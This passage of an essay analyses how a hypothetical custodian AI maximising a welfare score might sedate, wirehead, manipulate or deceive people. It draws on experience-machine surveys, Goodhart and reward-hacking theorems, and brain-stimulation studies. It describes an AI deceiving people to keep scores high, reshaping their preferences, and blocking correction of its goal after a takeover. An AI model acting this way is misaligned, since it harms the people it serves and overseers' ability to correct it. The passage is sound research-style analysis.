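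Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would accept the machine, but 53% would take an experience pill that made them feel better while leaving their view of the world intact, and 89% would take a functioning pill that improved their abilities. People evidently do not object to artificial improvement as such. But these results can't show how much distrust of machines matters, because the pills also leave people in touch with reality. Someone who takes the experience pill gives up having feelings that suit their situation, while the functioning pill requires giving up very little.

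Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that gives a constant high like heroin's, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% agreed that this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve". Of the studies, this scenario is the closest to wireheading by a custodian AI. However, the question was about what humanity should aim for, so people may have answered it on moral grounds. Some may also have imagined that constant pleasure would become boring, although the description rules this out.

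In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 77% of professional philosophers also said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, while about 13% said yes. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* tested whether philosophers' answers deserve more weight than other people's, and found them only slightly more consistent across different versions of the machine. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of lay people showed signs of having misimagined the scenario. Philosophers have also usually learned from textbooks that refusing is the right answer.

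These surveys can show whether the second step of Nozick's argument is true and whether the third best explains it, but they can't show directly what is good for people. The evidence so far suggests that reluctance to plug in is common but depends heavily on how the experimenter describes the choice, and that it probably has several causes. De Brigard has since taken a bolder position in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which adds risk aversion to the list of explanations and points to users of Second Life, an online virtual world, who find meaning and fulfilment there.

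### Real goods in a virtual world

Second Life differs from Nozick's machine because its users make their own choices and meet other people. Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, imagines a much more sophisticated version, a single virtual world shared by everyone connected. Friends there would be real people who really liked each other. Someone who climbed the virtual Kilimanjaro would have to plan, take risks and make decisions as on the real mountain, so the climb would be an achievement. Crisp concludes that many goods besides pleasure are available in such a world, and he doubts that being in the physical world matters to well-being at all.

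The philosopher David Chalmers defends a similar view in *Reality+* (2022). He argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, that virtual reality is therefore a genuine kind of reality, and that people can live meaningful lives in it. He does not defend Nozick's machine, because its users follow a script.

This view allows that a custodian AI could provide good lives in artificial surroundings, but it justifies few curated illusions. If the AI invents a person's friends and nobody is behind them, the person has no friends, whatever the world is made of. If it adjusts the mountain so that every climber reaches the top, climbing it is not much of an achievement. Crisp and Chalmers show that an illusion can include real friendship and achievement, but they don't show that an AI would include them.

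A commenter on Crisp's post proposed two further conditions. The inhabitants must be able to find out that their world is virtual, and living in it must not damage their ability to tell truth from falsehood. Crisp replied that whether knowledge matters doesn't depend on machines. He is right that the point is more general, but the conditions are still useful for distinguishing virtual worlds that people could live in knowingly from those that work only while people are deceived. An AI that needed high satisfaction scores might well deceive people, since those who learned the truth could become unhappy.

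### How a custodian AI differs from Nozick's machine

Nozick asks whether we would choose to plug into the machine, but a custodian AI may not offer a choice. Kieran Setiya describes a version closer to the situation of such an AI's captives, in which the victim doesn't know they have been plugged in. For a hedonist, being plugged in unknowingly doesn't change how good the life is. But a person can think life in the machine would be good and still deny that anyone is entitled to force it on them, so an AI could wrong people without making their lives worse. Choice also lets Nozick's users select the experiences they want, whereas an AI would select whatever raised its measure of welfare.

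Nozick's users are also mistaken about their surroundings, but they agreed to this in advance. People whom an AI deceives without asking are more like the children in his 1989 example. A convincing illusion might also require changing people's memories. Christopher Belshaw observed that ordinary people would find it odd to suddenly rival Proust as novelists, so a machine that offered extraordinary achievements would have to change their memories a great deal. He doubted that the same person would still be there to enjoy the result. An AI could avoid this problem by providing modest successes, or by starting with infants, who have few memories to change.

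If a machine takes in everyone at once, it removes one of the most common reasons for refusing, which is to keep real relationships with family and friends. Weijers's 2018 slides report a survey of 140 Americans in which 42% said that accepting a place in a very enjoyable machine would be best for them. He told 101 others that all their family and friends had already accepted places in separate machines, and 68% of them said that accepting would be best for them. They could still have cared about real relationships, since the only ones left to them outside were those they might form with strangers.

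A custodian AI that gradually moved people into illusions could exploit this. Each person who went in would make staying out less attractive for the rest, so the whole population could end up there even if hardly anyone had wanted that. Inglis's participants overwhelmingly rejected a future like that, although her machine offered only pleasure. Nozick thought that an illusion might be less objectionable if everyone shared it, but that it would still be objectionable.

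Finally, an AI concerned only with distress may not supply any rich experiences. Nozick made his machine as attractive as he could so that people could refuse it only for the sake of something besides pleasure. Sedation offers much less pleasure than his machine, so even hedonists have reason to refuse it.

### The four routes under each theory

The table gives a verdict on each route under the three kinds of theory, assuming again that the route works as intended.

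| Route | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation | Poor, but better than a miserable life | Bad, unless only the wants that remain count | Bad in nearly every respect |
| Wireheading | Excellent while the pleasure lasts | Bad by earlier wants; good if a craving for the current counts | Bad apart from the pleasure |
| Manipulation | As good as it feels | Good if changed wants count; bad if the AI changes only beliefs | Mixed, with real surroundings but little autonomy |
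| Curated illusion | As good as it feels | Bad for those who want their lives to be real | Depends on whether friends and choices are real |

Sedation is usually bad by a hedonist's standard because it removes pleasure along with pain. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary day contains 6 units of pleasure and 4 of pain, and a sedated day contains 1 unit of pleasure and no pain. The ordinary day is better, with a balance of 2 rather than 1. Sedation would be an improvement for someone with chronic pain whose days have a balance of −3, but only an AI that ignored pleasure would also sedate the person having ordinary days.

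Theories of welfare disagree most sharply about wireheading. If hedonism is true, it is the best life available, provided that the pleasure lasts, which is a question for neuroscience. A list theorist would say it contains one good and almost nothing else. Desire theorists have to decide whose desires count. Most people have plans they could not carry out while wireheaded, but someone whose only remaining desire is for the stimulation gets everything they want.

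Manipulation is probably the least bad of the four on a list theory, because people who have been talked into contentment may still have real children, real friends and useful work. How bad it is depends on what the AI has persuaded them of. Someone persuaded to enjoy gardening has lost much less than someone persuaded that a dead child is away at university. Desire theories that count only what people would want with full information imply that both cases are bad if the persuasion relied on falsehoods. Theories that count whatever people now want give no grounds for objecting to a change of wants once it is complete. They have the same weakness when people have come to want only what they can get.

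Desire theories do not imply that every curated illusion is bad for people either. A minority of people say they would enter Nozick's experience machine, and a desire theorist has to accept that it might be good for them. An AI could offer the machine to those people and leave the others alone, but it would have to care whether each person wanted it.

Someone unsure which theory is true has a strong reason to avoid all four routes when a pleasant real life is available. This applies the freebie problem as practical advice. If people could have real lives with the raised moods Pearce describes, a hedonist would lose nothing by preferring them to an equally pleasant illusion, and non-hedonists would gain. But this reasoning would persuade only an agent that is trying to find out what is good for people, and an AI with a fixed measure of pleasure has no such uncertainty.

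### Whether drugged survival beats extinction

Nozick excluded comparisons with terrible alternatives because he was asking whether the machine would provide the best life. A person could sensibly prefer the machine to torture and still think it far from the best life. But with a custodian AI, the alternative might be that everyone dies, which is the kind of comparison Nozick excluded.

One contributor to an online forum about AI argued that a drugged humanity would be better than a dead one. The contributor thinks researchers probably won't solve alignment in time, so they should also plan for less bad failures. The contributor compares two fire-safety systems. One would put out any fire automatically, but nobody can finish it before the fire is due. The other is ready, but it only gives people time to leave, and they lose the building. The contributor later explained that the post was a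 parable meant to make people think about contingency plans, and asked readers not to build an AI that drugs everyone.

A critic replied that they would rather humanity went extinct than spend its existence drugged, since that would not be an acceptable life. Hedonists have to disagree if the drugged life contains more pleasure than pain, because a small positive balance is better than none. Desire theorists would have to ask people, who would probably give different answers. A list theorist might say that a sedated life lacks nearly everything good but contains nothing bad, so it is almost worthless but not worse than nothing. De Brigard's prison scenario suggests that many people will accept an illusion when reality is bad enough, but it isn't much of a guide here because the alternative is extinction rather than a bad real life. Inglis did not ask her participants to compare her machine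 with extinction.

The critic also objected that nobody knows what a population on permanent, compulsory drugs would be like, and that an outcome that seems tolerable in theory could turn out to be much worse than death. The critic doubted that anyone could reliably aim an AI even at this outcome, because the AI would keep rewriting its own code. The contributor answered that an AI would try to preserve its original goal through any rewriting. Preserving the goal helps only if it was right to begin with, and a small error in specifying what counts as a tolerable life could then last as long as the AI did.

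The parable is most persuasive on its general point that some failures are worse than others. That point does not imply that a fallback plan should drug people into a stupor. Even the critic suggested something better, an AI that used drugs to keep people mentally stable while leaving them their normal moments of pleasure.

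## When pursuing a measure destroys what it measures

A custodian AI would have to optimise a measure of welfare quite strongly before the measure stopped tracking how well people live, and how strongly is partly a mathematical question. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. Researchers now use the term "Goodhart effect" for a proxy's tendency to stop tracking its target under strong optimisation, and since 2020 they have proved several theorems about when it occurs. These theorems make Yudkowsky's argument about extreme plans more precise, but they also show that the argument doesn't always hold, because each theorem requires conditions that a measure of welfare may not meet.

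### Four ways a welfare score can fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the effect. One, regressional Goodhart, occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which will produce some tall people who can't play. If a custodian AI copied the arrangements of whichever town reported the highest satisfaction, part of that town's lead would be due to luck or a local habit of giving cheerful answers. The error does little damage, since the town is probably still better than average and the AI can discount its score in advance.

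Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Hospital doses of pain relief improve both people's lives and their welfare scores, but a dose large enough to remove every discomfort also takes away most of what makes their lives good. This failure is harder to anticipate because ordinary doses don't reveal it.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. People with good lives complain less, so an AI might try to reduce complaints by punishing people who complain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a milder example, in which a language model's good answers tend to be long because they are informative, and rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

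In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the proxy itself. For example, the AI could tell people what to say in the survey, or alter their memories the night before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied models too weak to do this, and cautions that the trends it measured may break down in models that can.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose goal includes only some of the things people value. In the model, the world has *L* attributes, and people's utility *U* rises with each of them. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits which combinations of attributes are possible. *C* also rises with every attribute, so once that limit is reached, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The robot maximises a proxy that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. Each attribute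 *k* has a lowest possible value, *bₖ*.

Russell's observation about omitted features can be proved. If the robot's changes to the world eventually settle down, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

People might still be better off overall, because the attributes in the proxy have risen. The main theorem gives two conditions under which they end up worse off, whichever attributes the proxy names. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Given the first condition,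 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any level of utility, however bad, optimisation eventually takes people below it if the omitted attribute's lower limit is low enough.

Their example shows how much the harm depends on how low each attribute can fall. A company's recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If none of them can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1. That loss of about 30% is bad but not disastrous. It would be disastrous only if an attribute the system ignores could become terrible, as pain can.

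A custodian AI with a satisfaction score fits this model if satisfaction uses up something that the rest of a good life needs. Matter and energy probably aren't scarce enough for this, but a person's time is. Someone sedated for an hour can't spend that hour learning or seeing friends. The model fits less well where good things support one another. If people are satisfied because they have friends, taking the friends away frees nothing that the AI could use to increase satisfaction. Like the argument from edge instantiation, the theorem assumes a conflict between satisfaction and the rest of a good life.

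*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of measurements must under-invest in any quality the measurements leave out.

### Proxies that name everything

Putting everything people value into the proxy may not be enough to prevent harm. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) also examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and criticises the earlier model. According to the summary in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objects that the model considers only proxies that leave something out, when a proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than human values.

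Cross and colleagues analysed proxies of this kind, which rise with everything people value but may weigh those things differently than people do. They call a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If any efficient state is very bad by human standards, some such proxy will lead a powerful enough optimiser to it. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers is efficient, so some proxy ranks it first, even though that proxy values satisfaction. A custodian AI could similarly value autonomy and still leave people with none, as it did in the earlier comparison of routes when the weight on autonomy was too small.

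They also considered proxies that match people's ratings of almost every outcome. Suppose an AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings between them. It rates three of the settings as people do, including 0.9 for the one they like best, but it rates the setting that causes a crash at 1.0, so it will cause the crash. They proved that in a world that varies continuously, such a proxy exists however strict the developers' test is, because the proxy can differ from human values in a region too small for the test to exclude.

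These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They are probably right about proxies in general, since a random mistake is unlikely to favor exactly the worst outcome. But the mistakes in a satisfaction score aren't random. People living in a convincing illusion would report high satisfaction, so the illusion would score well even if nothing went wrong in training.

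A proxy can also fail by giving a little credit for something that is only useful as a means. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can earn another. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for each moment spent at an intermediate stage, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever. Comforting people in distress is often a step toward helping them live well, and an AI that got a little credit for comforting them might never go further.

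Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that designers must give a very capable AI at least *D*/*p* bits of information about people's preferences to make its objective safe. Here *D* is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, scaled by how good the result has to be, and *p* is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If *p* is tiny, the designers can't know which safe outcomes will be achievable, so they have to identify a great many. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list could contain millions or billions of outcomes.

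The theorem's weak point is its assumption that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the difficulty remains because the groups may be no easier to achieve than single outcomes. But human values generalise much more than this. Someone who refuses electrodes will refuse nearly every variation on them, and an AI that has learned from human writing already has a lot of this information. The catastrophe they have in mind may also look nothing like our world. Their theorem gives us reason to distrust fixed objectives, but not to expect contented captives in particular.

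### How large the errors can get

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split a plan's measured score *M* into its true value *V* and an error *X*, so that *M* = *V* + *X*. In one of their models of optimisation, an agent picks at random from all the plans that score above some threshold, and becomes a stronger optimiser as the threshold rises.

The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger, so that extreme errors are still fairly common. If heavy-tailed errors are independent of true value, and plans of extremely high true value are much rarer than extreme errors, then the expected true value falls back to the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If large errors become rare fast enough, and true value has no upper limit, the expected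 true value instead rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call the first case "catastrophic Goodhart", which is slightly misleading because the agent does as well on average as someone choosing plans at random.

Suppose, for example, that plans become ten times rarer with each extra point of true improvement in people's lives. In the light-tailed case, errors also become ten times rarer with each extra point. In the heavy-tailed case, the probability of an error of *x* points is proportional to 1/(*x* + 1)³. The table gives the expected true improvement from a plan with a given score.

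| Measured score | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.13 |

The average plan improves lives by 0.11 points. If the measure's errors are light-tailed, half of any score reflects real improvement. If they are heavy-tailed, about one plan in 11,000 has an error of 20 points, but only about one in 10²⁰ improves lives by that much, so a plan that scores 20 almost certainly owes its score to error.

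The usual errors in a satisfaction score, such as those from mood or politeness, are small. Someone who controls everything a person sees could produce much larger ones. This is some reason to expect the errors to have heavy tails once a custodian AI's plans include curated illusions, even if researchers find no heavy tails in survey data from ordinary life.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judges. They scored tens of thousands of random and machine-written texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

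Earlier experiments had found that pursuing these scores eventually makes the answers worse, which would not have happened if light tails were enough to make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of true value, and they illustrate this with a simple counterexample. True value follows a standard bell curve. Mediocre plans, within one standard deviation of the average, have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. The score is right on average for every level of true value, and large errors are very rare. But very high scores come far more often from mediocre plans with large positive errors than from excellent plans, so strong optimisation again achieves nothing.

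Dependence between true value and the measure's error can also make optimisation harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it does damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that true value and error are independent. When both follow bell curves, the expected true value of plans scoring above a high threshold *m* is about *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), where *a* is the variance of true value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. This is positive whenever the measure and the goal were positively correlated to begin with, so such a measure keeps helping however hard the AI pursues it.

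Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low true value, so true value falls to its minimum as the score rises. Manufactured contentment is more like this case than the bell-curve one, because the plans that deceive people most thoroughly produce the largest errors and probably also some of the worst lives. Heavier tails don't always mean more danger, though, because lighter-tailed errors made true value fall faster in this case.

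### Measures the AI can raise by changing the person

All these results treat the gap between a measure and people's welfare as an error. But if the AI raises a measure of satisfied preferences by changing what people want, the measure may contain no error.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI that can change what people want. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent making a series of decisions, which consists of possible states of the world, available actions, the probabilities that each action leads to each state, and a reward for each step. The paper's dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of *θ* has its own reward function, *R_θ*, and the AI's actions can change *θ* as well as the world.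 The same action can therefore be good according to a person's current preferences and bad according to their earlier ones.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Showing him the theories scores −100 by his original wants and +100 by his altered ones. Suppose doing nothing scores zero, and the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step according to his wants at the time. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every one of *H* steps, the first scores −100 and each of the others +100, so the total is 100(*H* − 2). Influencing Bob therefore scores worse than doing nothing over one step, the same over two, and better over three or more. Over 1,000 steps the total is 99,800, so his original objection hardly affects it.

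Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person has two possible sets of wants and the AI can't undo a change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change, the change is worthwhile for an AI with a long enough planning horizon. A custodian AI that looked decades ahead could meet this condition just by making people easier to please.

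Shortening an AI's planning horizon prevents only some of its influence on people. An AI that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a plan to change someone's outlook over a year. But it will still show people clickbait, because it gets the clicks immediately, before people lose trust.

Scoring everything by the person's original wants would remove the AI's incentive to create wants that are easier to satisfy. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his wants, the AI will keep showing him the theories. If he loses interest by chance, it will draw him back in, ignoring what he now wants. Asking him again every year may not help, because he will ask to remain a conspiracy theorist as long as the AI keeps him one.

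This rule can even reward changing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he was living it. An AI that scores outcomes by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he has lost that ambition and rates every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI could pursue when people's wants change.

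| Objective | Wants that determine the score | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Often rewards changing their wants |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Can reward manipulation even over one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Locks those wants in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Cannot improve on that course, and may still reward influence |
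| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, provided that they develop as they would have without the AI | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current wants, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone picks as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still push people away from that set |
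| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Every objective either rewards some unwanted influence or forbids nearly everything. Extrapolated volition is a type of privileged reward. ParetoUD is the most cautious, since it lets the AI act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction under every set of wants the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition.

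The finding is less bleak than it looks, because the examples prove only that each objective can fail, not that it usually does. The model also has no direct way to represent people's preferences about how their own wants should change. Many people would be glad if a good teacher led them to love opera but would resent a drug that had the same effect. An objective that took such preferences into account might do better than any of the eight, though someone would have to specify which kinds of change are acceptable.

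The mathematics can't determine whether the influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues note that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. A child who hates music lessons but grows up to love them fits those numbers quite well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and argues that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should try to govern it responsibly. This is sensible advice if developers remain in charge, but they would not be in charge under a custodian AI.

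### When a proxy survives

A proxy is safe to pursue if its errors are small enough. Suppose no plan's score differs from its true value by more than *e*. The highest-scoring plan then has a true value within 2*e* of the best available, however hard the AI searches. If *e* is 1 on a ten-point scale, people lose at most two points. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart, as they define it. But a life worth two could still get the maximum satisfaction score of ten, and a limit based on the size of the errors is of little use when they can be nearly as large as the scale.

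A proxy's errors may be small only in familiar situations, which is a reason to keep the AI close to them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving under which the proxy and the true goal are correlated. Reward hacking, in the definition that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates, occurs when pursuing the proxy gives a worse true result than the reference policy does. The proposed remedy penalises the AI for bringing about situations that would be rare under the reference policy, with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker. If the AI's proxy score minus the penalty still improves, the true result provably improves too. This kind of penalty improved true performance in every environment tested.

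*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) similarly ties guarantees for language models to coverage, meaning how well the model's existing behaviour includes the good answers. Human life as it is would be a natural reference policy for a custodian AI. Nobody has data on how people fare after thirty years in an illusion, so a penalty for unfamiliar situations would count heavily against trying it. But as with low-impact goals, the AI's takeover would already have changed the human life it was meant to stay close to.

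People can also keep correcting the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot that doesn't waste resources can keep making people better off if they regularly update its goal to whatever they now care about most. This works only if the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react or prevent them from changing its goal, and a custodian AI could easily do both.

The remaining option is weak optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, that even a proxy containing very little information about people's preferences can produce some benefit if the AI pursues it gently enough. In the heavy-tailed column of the table above, too, settling for plans that score 2 gives people about four times as much true improvement as insisting on plans that score 20. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor in which the AI picks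 at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary plans instead of taking the very best. An AI that picks from the top 1% makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it is among ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in a million involves electrodes, the AI chooses electrodes at most once in 10,000 decisions on average.

Gentle optimisation is a good safeguard for a single decision, but a custodian AI would keep making such decisions for as long as it held power. If it made one a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing electrodes, the chance that it would choose them at least once in a century would be about 97%. Gentle optimisation would therefore protect people for long only if they could undo a bad choice, or if almost none of the ordinary plans the AI drew on were that bad.

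## Whether drugs or brain stimulation can keep people content

Predictions that an AI would use electrodes or drugs to satisfy a measure of happiness usually assume that these can keep a person content for years. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, gives a strong version of this assumption, writing that direct brain stimulation is believed to be the most pleasurable experience possible and that, unlike drugs, it does not lose its effect with use. Much of the evidence that it is so pleasurable comes from animals, which can't describe what they feel, and researchers have hardly tested in people whether the effect lasts.

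### Rats that worked for a current

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was sending quarter-second bursts of current into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then reported that rats would press a lever to get the current. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* reports that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. In one early experiment, rats sought stimulation at 36 of 76 electrodes placed roughly at random in the middle and front of the brain, and avoided it at 11.

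Olds also found that hungry rats often ignored food to stimulate themselves. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats access to food and the current during the same single hour each day, and some of the rats starved. But when Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats both food and the lever around the clock, the rats kept eating. Yampolskiy's claim that stimulation displaced all interest in food, water and sleep and led to an early death is therefore too general. A custodian AI could in any case prevent starvation by feeding people by tube.

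What the rats felt matters more. Olds called the stimulated sites pleasure centres in 1956, but in his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that it was still an open question whether the sites had anything like pleasure in common.

### What the first human patients did and said

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. His most famous subject, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression whose sexual orientation Heath wanted to change, an aim now recognised as unethical. Heath gave him a button that stimulated the septal region, deep in the front of the brain. B-19 pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds, and 900 and 1,500 times on other occasions, according to Heath's counts, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*.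 He protested whenever Heath took the button away. Moan and Heath (1972) wrote in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that he reported pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

An earlier patient, a man with narcolepsy, carried a stimulator for 17 weeks while a counter recorded which of several buttons he pressed. Delgado (1969) writes in *Physical Control of the Mind* that this patient also favoured the septal region. The patient said stimulation there made him feel "good", as if an orgasm were approaching, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious.

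*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a worse case, quoted at length in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain, and soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. She enjoyed the current most at 75% of full strength with short bursts at the maximum. At worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and got a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current, although strong stimulation gave her bouts of racing heartbeat. Sometimes she begged for limits on her access, then demanded the stimulator back soon after. During the last two years the report covers, while using the device compulsively, she also had anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself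 and was almost completely inactive.

By then she would probably have rated her satisfaction with life as low, and she was plainly distressed. But an AI that judged people's preferences by what they choose would have counted her as a success, since she chose the current thousands of times. She also expressed a preference when she asked for limits, but an AI that only counted button presses would miss it.

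### Why pressing a button need not mean pleasure

The psychologist Kent Berridge separates two things that usually go together. "Wanting" makes something attractive and drives an animal to get it, while "liking" is the pleasure of having it. He measures liking in rats by their facial expressions. Like human babies, they react to sweet tastes with one set of expressions and to bitter tastes with another, which includes gaping. In 1991, he and Valenstein tested rats with electrodes that delivered rewarding stimulation to the hypothalamus. The current made the rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but they showed no more signs of enjoying sweetness and, if anything, more signs of disgust.

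Many rewarding electrodes cause the brain to release dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers long regarded as the source of pleasure. Rats that have lost about 99% of the relevant dopamine still react to sugar with normal liking, and people with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rate sweet tastes as highly as anyone else. Extra dopamine increases the effort that animals make for a reward but not their liking for it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, cites human evidence for the same split between effort and liking, from an experiment in which cocaine addicts worked for doses too small for them to feel. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, applies the distinction to food and holds that the drive to eat can grow while the enjoyment does not.

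If an electrode produces only wanting, each press makes the next one feel urgent, and a person could press all day without much pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, apply this idea to the classic cases. They point out that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying the current felt nice, and that the current made him want sex rather than serving as a substitute for it. The woman with the thalamic electrode described erotic feelings mixed with anxiety and great thirst. Heath had written in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients will press at high rates for reasons other than pleasure.

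This is a good argument against treating button-pressing as a measure of pleasure, but it doesn't show that these patients felt none. B-19 did report pleasure, if Heath's account is accurate. That is hard to know, since Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into his data. Berridge and Kringelbach themselves accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure.

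Delgado describes a survey in which doctors stimulated 643 points in the brains of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. The patients became relaxed or a little sleepy and felt well at 360 points, and were in a definitely good mood at 31. They laughed out loud and asked for more at only eight, while about 200 points produced unpleasant reactions such as fear and sadness. The doctors judged these reactions by eye, and some patients may have been trying to please them. Still, mild calm was about nine times as common as stronger pleasure, so stimulation seems more promising for an AI that aims to remove distress than for one that aims to produce ecstasy.

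At three further points, patients enjoyed the stimulation, then felt completely satisfied and wanted no more for some time. These may have been among the best electrodes in the survey, but an AI that inferred pleasure from how often people pressed for stimulation would rank them near the bottom and prefer the electrode that took over the woman's life.

Real pleasure seems to depend on small "hotspots" where certain drugs increase liking. The one in a rat's nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain, is about a cubic millimetre and takes up a tenth of the structure. Opioids injected there can double a rat's liking for sugar, whereas dopamine injected in the same place increases only wanting. Opioids injected further back halve the liking. Researchers are still mapping these sites. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (March 2026) reports another, and *The nucleus accumbens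 shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot* (Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) reports one in mice. The rat experiments show that drugs can make a sweet taste more pleasant, but not that drugs in a hotspot can produce pleasure when there is nothing to enjoy, which an AI would need to make people happy lying still.

### Modern implants

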